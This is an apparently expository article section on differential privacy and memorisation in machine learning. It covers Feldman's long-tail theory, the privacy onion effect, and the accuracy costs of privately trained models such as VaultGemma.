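For example, suppose each run is ε-DP with ε = 1 and gives a bad model 73.1% of the time if Alice's record is in the data and 26.9% of the time if it is not. A developer trains ten models and publishes the best. The published model is bad only if all ten are, which happens 4.4% of the time with Alice's record but only about 2 times per million without it. A bad published model raises the odds that Alice's record was used by a factor of about 22,000, or e^10. The ε for the whole process is therefore 10, although each run has ε = 1.

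The guarantee also covers only the data used in differentially private training. If a developer trains a model on web text in the ordinary way and then fine-tunes it privately on emails, ε applies to the emails, and someone whose blog was in the web text has no guarantee for that blog.

The limit doesn't protect the training records while the developer stores them, and someone who steals them doesn't need to attack the model. The NIST draft places security, access control and exposure during data collection among the layers below ε and the unit of privacy.

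Two training runs with the same ε and δ can protect people to different degrees. Hayes and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks succeeded at significantly different rates under different DP-SGD settings with the same guarantee. This is possible because a single pair of ε and δ does not fix the whole trade-off curve. The NIST draft advises developers to report all the original privacy parameters so that others can recalculate the guarantee for a different δ.

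## What limiting memorisation costs in accuracy

A private learner cannot reliably fit an example whose label it would be unlikely to guess without training on that example. Suppose a dataset contains one photo of a rare bird, and models trained without the photo label it correctly in 1% of runs. By the inequality p ≤ e^ε q, models trained with the photo at ε = 1 label it correctly in at most 2.7% of runs. Reaching 90% requires an ε of at least ln 90, about 4.5. DP-SGD needs an ε of about 21, under the Gaussian approximation with δ = 10^(−5).

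A model that cannot fit the only training photo of a rare bird species will probably also misclassify the next photo of that species. Failing to fit a mislabelled photo, such as a dog labelled as a ship, does no such harm. The accuracy lost to differential privacy therefore depends on how much of the data consists of rare cases.

### Why accurate learners memorise

Feldman introduced the memorisation score while arguing that accurate learners have to memorise. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. In a long-tailed dataset, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. Such a dataset contains many singletons, examples that are the only one from their subpopulation.

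Fitting a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation, helps only if that subpopulation appears again in new data. In a dataset of n examples, fitting a singleton from a subpopulation with frequency about 1/n can reduce the error on new data by about 1/n. Fitting one from a subpopulation a thousand times rarer barely reduces it. The learner cannot distinguish these cases, because each subpopulation appears only once in the training data.

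Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 examples with two possible labels. Half of all inputs come from 25,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half come from more than a billion subpopulations, so rare that the dataset is unlikely to contain two examples from any of them. About 9,200 examples from the first group and 25,000 from the second will be the only ones from their subpopulation. Fitting the 9,200 would lower the error by about 9 percentage points, but the learner cannot tell them from the 25,000, so it has to fit all 34,200 to be sure of including them.

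Mislabelled singletons cause the same difficulty, because the dataset has no other example of the subpopulation to contradict the label. If the given label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to fit it. But when a mislabelled photo comes from a common subpopulation, the other photos show what the label should be, and fitting the wrong label can make the model worse.

### The price of each example left unfitted

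Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that the learner gets wrong. In simplified form,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ (tau) is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

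where E is an average over the possible frequencies. The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once, so τ weights each frequency by that chance.

The proof sums the error over subpopulations. Each contributes the chance that the model gets it wrong, multiplied by its expected frequency given the data. The labels carry no information about the frequencies, so every subpopulation seen once has the same expected frequency, τ. The total error is lowest when the model fits everything it has seen, and each subpopulation seen once that it gets wrong adds τ.

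Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, about 17% are singletons and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, because some subpopulations never appear in the data. A learner that guesses the labels of singletons at random has an error about 7 points higher.

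The earlier limits on p give the corresponding cost for a private learner. The table applies them to this example, where models trained without a singleton guess its label 10% of the time:

| ε | Singletons fitted, from ε alone | Error added | Singletons fitted, DP-SGD (Gaussian) | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 27% | at least 5.8 points | at most 16% | at least 6.7 points |
| 2 | at most 74% | at least 2.1 | at most 22% | at least 6.3 |
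| 4 | at most 98% | at least 0.1 | at most 36% | at least 5.1 |
| 8 | almost all | almost 0 | at most 65% | at least 2.8 |

The unavoidable accuracy cost implied by ε alone almost disappears by ε = 4. For DP-SGD at the same ε, most of that cost remains, because the tighter Gaussian limits that restrict attackers also restrict accuracy on rare cases.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Unpredictable labels.** The learner can't work out a singleton's label from other subpopulations. A model that has learned general features of birds may do better than a guess, which reduces the cost.
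- **Unknown frequencies.** The learner may know how frequencies are distributed overall, but not which subpopulation has which frequency.
- **A real long tail.** If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, Feldman proves that ignoring singletons costs almost nothing.
- **Shared predictions.** For data such as photographs, where no input appears twice, the price holds only to the extent that fitting one example changes the model's predictions on the rest of its subpopulation.

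Label noise reduces the accuracy lost by not fitting a singleton, but doesn't eliminate it. If the singleton's label has an 80% chance of being right and the next most likely label has a 10% chance, the loss is 0.7τ.

### Small groups pay more

The loss in accuracy also varies between groups in the same dataset. Feldman considers 60,000 examples, 50,000 from a large group and 10,000 from a small one, each with 5,000 subpopulations and ten labels. The learner's memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5, which for ten labels is equivalent to an ε of about 1.8. This limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the large group's lowest possible error of 1.8%, and about 3.5 points to the small group's 11.3%.

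Feldman notes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed the same pattern in private training in 2019. A guarantee that treats every record equally can therefore reduce the model's accuracy most for groups with few records.

### Memorised photographs and the test images they help

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with the thousands of models they had trained to estimate memorisation scores. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with scores of 0.3 or more cut accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than typical ones, even though they included outliers and labelling mistakes.

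The theory also predicts that memorising an image should mainly help a model label a few similar images. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised the chance of labelling the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image.

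They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

This is good evidence that some memorisation is useful, but near-duplicates inflate the figures. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photos from the same session, which Feldman and Zhang attribute to the way the datasets were collected. The other pairs, more than 80% of the total, usually showed similar but separate scenes. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that Zheng and Jiang found supporting evidence in language tasks, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization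 Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model combine rare features.

### Tasks that require irrelevant details

The results so far require the learner to remember only labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which, to be accurate, the learner must also retain most of the content of its singletons, including parts irrelevant to the label.

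In one task, each example is a string of d random bits, except that members of a cluster share the same values in a small set of positions. The learner has to recognise new members. Suppose d is 10,000 and a cluster fixes 300 of the bits. A new member will agree with an old one in about 5,150 positions, and an unrelated string will agree in about 5,000, give or take 50. Counting agreements therefore identifies members about 93% of the time. But with only one old example, the learner doesn't know which 300 positions matter. If it keeps a random tenth of the bits to save space, its accuracy drops to about 68%.

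Brown and colleagues prove that for such tasks any learner with near-optimal accuracy must return a model containing a constant fraction of all nd bits in its training data. They count only information that would be new to someone who already knows the true distribution, so what the learner has found out about the clusters is excluded. For a task modelled on predicting the next symbol in a text, the model must contain nearly all the information about a large subset of the examples.

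A learner that is ε-DP for replacing a record can return a model with at most about 1.44ε bits of information per record, but these tasks require thousands. Private learners must therefore lose accuracy on them.

The theorem does not show that an attacker could extract the bits in practice. Brown and colleagues tested that separately on simple classifiers, including neural networks, trained on synthetic clusters. Their attacks searched for inputs that the classifier assigned to the target cluster with high probability, and recovered singletons very successfully. Their proofs assume that clusters are unrelated, a large simplification for language or images.

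### How the need falls as data grows

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study learners that have several examples from the same cluster. In the bit-string task, a second example lets the learner discard every position where the two disagree, which is about half of the irrelevant positions. Each further example halves the number that remain. With fewer irrelevant positions, the learner can also use a smaller sample of the remaining positions, so the information it must retain falls about fourfold with each example, as d/2^(2n) for n examples.

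When clusters are clouds of points around a centre, which is closer to how neural networks represent data, the need to memorise falls more slowly as a cluster gains examples. For normally distributed clouds in d dimensions, the model must retain on the order of d/n bits about a cluster's n examples together. With 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 bits for ten, or about 100 for each of the ten. Feldman and colleagues show that simple learners match this limit, up to logarithmic factors, for n up to about √d.

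More data helps private learners for a similar reason. The guarantee for one record limits what a model can learn from that record, but it limits much less what the model can learn from a pattern that many records share. Suppose models trained on no examples of a species give its label 1% of the time. At ε = 1, that rate can be at most 2.7% after one example, 20% after three and 94% after six.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that their results apply to language models, because a model predicting the next word also has to sort contexts into clusters, many of them rare. The analogy is plausible, but they do not prove anything about actual text.

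### Removing the most exposed examples

If memorisation is concentrated in a few outliers, a developer could try deleting them and training normally on the rest. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data, used LiRA to measure how exposed each image was, and removed the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 images.

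At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had found 1.5% of members in the full dataset but only 0.1% of those outside the 5,000 images. Removing the 5,000 should therefore have left a rate of about 0.1%. After retraining on the remaining 45,000, the rate was 0.6%, so the attack now found images it had previously missed.

Carlini and colleagues checked several explanations:

- **Measurement noise.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
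- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicated images from the dataset.
- **Freed capacity.** A network might memorise new images because it no longer needs room for the old ones. But the effect persisted when they filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100.

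They think ordinary images most likely become outliers once the more extreme ones are removed. If the data contain only two photos of an unusual kind of aeroplane and one is removed, the other becomes the only one of its kind.

Removal more than halved the attack's success and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. But it provides no ε, and a measurement made before the removal no longer describes the risk to the people who remain. If a company deletes the records of the most exposed people at their request, it may increase the risk to others.

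### What private models lose today

*VaultGemma* gives the clearest figures for a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares the model's scores, in percent, with those of the non-private Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
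| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The largest relative loss is on trivia, which fits the long-tail theory because many trivia answers appear in few documents. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

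Private training also used large batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences, and its 100,000 steps added up to about four passes through the training data. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such batches feasible.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with the same mix of training data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 2 2B 49.4% and GPT-2 27.7%. The private model made false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out.

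They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on articles written after its original training data. Without differential privacy, its score on the AI topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it rose only to 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

Another experiment, by Ramesh and colleagues, suggests that current methods lose more accuracy than the guarantee requires. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, repeating some of them 60 times in each of 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. The mathematical limit allows a model to learn something that appears 900 times, so the obstacle was the amount of noise that DP-SGD added. With a much larger dataset, the same ε would require less noise relative to the signal from a repeated fact.

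VaultGemma was still the standard example of private pretraining in 2026. Sinha (2026) presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a Google talk given in June. In November, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned it and three other small models with and without privacy in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. The tasks included sorting news stories into four topics and judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

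| Model | News topics, no privacy | News topics, ε = 5 | Inference, no privacy | Inference, clipping only | Inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 63.9 | 32.4 |

Clipping gradients without adding noise hardly lowered accuracy and often raised it, so the drop in accuracy came from the noise. VaultGemma ended up at chance level on the inference task. But private training stopped the models from repeating personal data. Without it, Llama reproduced 95% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 20 times in its training data. With ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any, even those that appeared 50 times.

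These losses are probably larger than they need to be. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of passes and batch size of 64 with and without privacy, to isolate the effect of the noise. Private training usually needs much larger batches, which spread the noise in each step over more examples.
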